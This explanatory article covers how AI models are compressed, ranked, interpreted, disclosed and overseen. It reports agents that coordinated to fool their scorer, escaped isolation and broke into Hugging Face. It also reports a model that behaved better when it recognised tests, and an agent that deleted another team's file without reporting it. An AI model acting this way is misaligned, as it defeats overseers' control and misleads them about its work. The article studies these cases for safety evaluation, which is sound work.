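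- **Lower numerical precision.** With 4 bits per parameter, the same model takes up 35 gigabytes and needs 10 milliseconds per token. But 4 bits can represent only 16 values. If these are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, a parameter of 0.37 becomes 0.33. Many small rounding errors can make the answers worse, so developers have to test the result.
- **Distillation.** Developers train a small model to imitate a large one. The small model learns from the probabilities the large one gives to many possible next tokens, which contain more information than the one token that came next in the text. A distilled model with 8 billion parameters would need under 5 milliseconds per token at 16 bits.
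- **Activating part of the network.** In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component picks a few blocks of the network for each token and skips the rest. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them per token. It still needs enough memory for all 671 billion.

Servers also process many people's requests together, so that one reading of the parameters serves all of them. Grouping more requests lowers the cost per answer but can make each person wait longer.

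These savings matter commercially. Most models that anyone can download compete on cost, control and latency rather than on being the most capable, according to OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Compression also complicates audits because a safety test of the original model may not hold for a compressed version, so an auditor needs to know which version customers are using.

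### Rankings that people use without trusting

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and a steepness a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch's index uses the values that best fit all the published scores, so it can compare two models given different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is about four months' progress. Within a week, OpenAI had a model that roughly tied it. The index does not measure price,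 latency or whether anyone can follow a model's reasoning.

In another kind of ranking, the arena, users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The software turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their comparisons.

For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada about how much leaderboards influence their choice of models. Five had barely heard of leaderboards. Seven chose models mainly on the advice of colleagues, and seven thought companies could tune a model to do well on a fixed benchmark. The paper describes all eight as sceptical of leaderboards, but its count of coded interviews gives six. The researchers still used rankings to narrow the choice, which one of them compared to a "prior". The pressure to use a top-ranked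 model came mostly from publishing. All three who worked on language processing said reviewers expected comparisons with the best current systems, while those in human–computer interaction and privacy reported no such pressure.

All eight researchers preferred arenas to fixed tests, partly because real users write the questions. Yet Sadeghi and colleagues cite research in which removing a tiny fraction of the votes changed which model ranked first. When asked what was missing, seven researchers wanted to see the cost, and some also wanted failure rates, latency and separate scores for tasks such as mathematics. The list of requests doesn't include a measure of interpretability. Eight people from one university can't represent the field, but their requests fit how companies sell these models.

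A leaderboard also reveals little about why one model beats another. Diaz-Rodriguez argues in *Position* (2026) that a higher score is hard to interpret when a developer changes the data, the design and the amount of computation at the same time, because one change may have raised the score while another lowered it.

### How a model got from Dallas to Austin

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find what inside a network causes it to give an answer. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one experiment, the model correctly produced "Austin" to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers wanted to know whether it had first identified the state as Texas or had only learned that "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" go together.

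The network's individual units are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. The researchers worked around this as follows:

1. They trained a second network to imitate part of the model's computation using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas.
2. They ran the sentence about Dallas and calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer.
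3. They discarded the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand, which left a diagram small enough to read.
4. They tested the diagram by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A weaker connection ran directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both routes.

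For the test, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". When they activated features for the Byzantine Empire, it answered "Constantinople". This is good evidence because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the answer changed as they predicted, just as it did when the photographer's tag was pasted onto a picture of a car.

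The method left most of the model's behaviour unexplained. It gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the sentences the team tried, and even then captured only part of the computation. It did not explain how the model decides which earlier words to use, and the second network imitated the model imperfectly. A person needed a few hours to understand the diagram for a text of a few dozen words, while an agent working for a day may read and write millions of words.

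The researchers also compared the model's explanation of its arithmetic with the computation they had traced. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the sum while another computed the last digit, 5. When asked how it had done the addition, the model's answer described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, which was plausible but did not match the traced computation.

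Anthropic used interpretability research to assess Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in September 2025. Its researchers found internal patterns associated with recognising that a situation was artificial. When they suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that part of its good behaviour depended on recognising tests. Anthropic published the finding with the model's other safety results and released the model. Interpretability was one input to the release decision, but most of the evidence came from tests of behaviour.

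### Reasoning that people can read

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers adopted the practice because it improves the answers, so any transparency it provides is largely a by-product. The steps may still help a reader find where a calculation went wrong or notice that an agent has written a plan to cheat.

But written reasoning is only partial evidence about the model's computation. The text can leave out something that influenced the answer, or include steps that had no effect on it, as with the driving models whose reasoning made little difference to their driving. Suspicious text is a good reason to investigate, but finding none is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

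### Disclosure in the index and under EU law

A company can disclose a lot about a model whose internal workings nobody can interpret. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced mainly by researchers at Stanford University, scores developers out of 100 on what they make public, including the wages of the people who label their data. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues report that ten developers averaged 37 points in the first edition, in October 2023.

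The average transparency score rose to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40 in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies disclosed least about their training data, training computation, and how people used the models after release. The scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney.

The average score could have fallen even if no company had become more secretive, because the index itself changed. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to change the original criteria, and the index also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Still, Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, a large drop to attribute to new criteria alone. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models behind the scores, including OpenAI's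 o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which the companies have since replaced.

A company's customers seem to affect how much it discloses. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the four companies that sell only to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they built their models. Business customers may ask for this information before signing a contract, while few individual users would.

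The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose some information about them, but not to make them interpretable. Since August 2025, developers have had to keep technical documents for regulators that cover the model's design and the computation used to train it. They must also give information to companies that build on their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for "systemic" risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

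Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models itself, restricting their sale and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). These evaluations matter because an index can score only what a company chooses to publish. But much of what the Commission receives will stay confidential, so better disclosure to regulators may not raise a company's public score.

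OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May to show how its practices fit the EU's rules and a similar Californian law. The company applies its risk assessments to its released models and, in some cases, to models used only inside the company that might get around human oversight. An incident that summer showed why internal models also matter.

### When developers treat the model as a hazard

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, where they were supposed to work separately and without internet access. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them instead exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to fool the program that scored them. Some also reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026)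 says the agents used an internal service for software packages as a message board and to reach the internet.

In November, OpenAI set out its revised safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. They change as a model moves through three stages, and both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. The table summarises the account in 日本時事新聞. Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developers intend.

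| Stage | Use of the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal | Employees' real work, with access to company code and the internet | Alignment, filters for dangerous requests, monitoring |
| Public | Customers' work | Alignment, filters, investigations after the fact |

OpenAI does not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. It trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and has its strongest models attack the barriers to look for gaps. A central control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no off switch. Like a robot's monitor, the control does not require anyone to understand the network.

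On 20 September, an agent in training used a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. The 35-second limit covers only the time after somebody gives the order to stop, and deciding to give it took much longer.

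OpenAI also wants to base its decisions on safety cases, the structured arguments that evaluators of self-driving cars ask for. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" but says they will be harder to make rigorous than in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. Some claims, such as that a model can't reach the internet, are fairly easy to support, because engineers can inspect the network's connections and attack them. It is much harder to show that the model would behave well if it did reach the internet, because no list of tests covers everything it might do.

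Developers now also use capability scores to decide when a model needs more safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that nine developers' policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company must add safeguards. A high score on a hacking test may help to sell a model to security companies, but it can also delay its release. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for stronger safeguards: early evidence that its Astra might reach the company's highest threshold for hacking, and the break-in at Hugging Face. Evaluation has also widened, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes assessments of biological, chemical and hacking abilities, of the model's ability to improve AI, and of deception.

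Such reviews can stop a release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

### A benchmark for cheating

Companies write most of this evidence about their own products. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public alternative, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, with 17 benchmarks. One measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, with several runs of each.

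In Faisal's example of cheating, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. A test that measured only free space would have recorded a success. Agents also cheat by tampering with the scoring program or by going where they have no permission to be.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
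|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom scores is far too large to be chance, but small differences mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The ranking changes with the hazard. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions an attacker had hidden in material the agent was reading.

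Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that whether a model can do a task is a fact about the world, but people have to decide by discussion what counts as safe, aligned or interpretable. They therefore doubt that benchmarks suit such questions, and they fear that a field organised around scores will neglect work whose value it can't yet measure. The tracker partly addresses this concern, because people had to decide that deleting a colleague's file was cheating but could then count how often it happened. The count still covers only the kinds of cheating that somebody thought to include.

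The tracker also shares some weaknesses with other benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this problem and describes two other sources of evidence: monitoring of real use, and audits in which investigators try to provoke bad behaviour. Gray Swan also has a possible conflict of interest because it sells private tests to developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

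### Why a company might not wait

A company that delays a model for safety reasons may lose customers to one that does not. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). The company still made an operating loss of $567 million and had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing. It needs much more revenue to pay for that, and better models are the obvious way to get it.

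Competition can also weaken the rules a company sets for itself. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, but a less careful company could still lead a more careful one to lower its standard.

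OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company said this put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it has proposed rules for every leading developer. The proposal does not settle what level of ability should trigger the first safety check or how a developer would pass it. Lehane acknowledges that the leading laboratories still largely set their own rules, and asks the US Congress for compulsory ones. Common rules would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful, though a large company might also find them easier to afford than a small one.

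### A proof that needs no trust in the model

For a few tasks, people can trust a model's answer without any of this evidence about the model. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this statement about prime numbers since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, describes the work.

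The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Each step must follow from definitions and earlier steps by fixed rules. To check that 2 + 2 = 4, for instance, Lean can expand each number into repeated additions of one and confirm that the two sides match. The part of Lean that applies these rules is small enough for experts to inspect, and other people have written separate checkers. The day after the release, Lean's community certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

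People still had to read the statement at the top. The hypothesis is that every complex number at which the zeta function equals zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of exactly ½. If someone had mistakenly defined the function as always equal to 1, it would never equal zero, and Lean would have accepted a short proof of a worthless statement. But people can check a definition and a few lines by hand, which would be impractical for 17 million lines.

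The certificate does not depend on how Claude found the proof, which would still be correct if the model had guessed, copied or reasoned in a way no person could follow. The certificate also does not make the argument easy to understand. Even the 76,000-line version that appeared five days later would fill about 1,900 pages at 40 lines to a page.

This approach works when people can define a correct answer precisely in advance and checking an answer is much easier than finding one. For example, confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 is quicker than finding the factors of 8,051. A computer can check a school timetable against a list of rules, or a program against a formal description of what it should do. The description may leave something out, as Uber's rules for its car did. Ordinary software tests are weaker still because they cover only the cases someone wrote down.

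When a doctor asks a language model whether to send a pneumonia patient home, software cannot check the answer, because nobody knows at that point whether the patient will recover there. Software could check that a suggested dose is below the legal maximum, much as a robot's monitor checks that the robot is at a safe distance.
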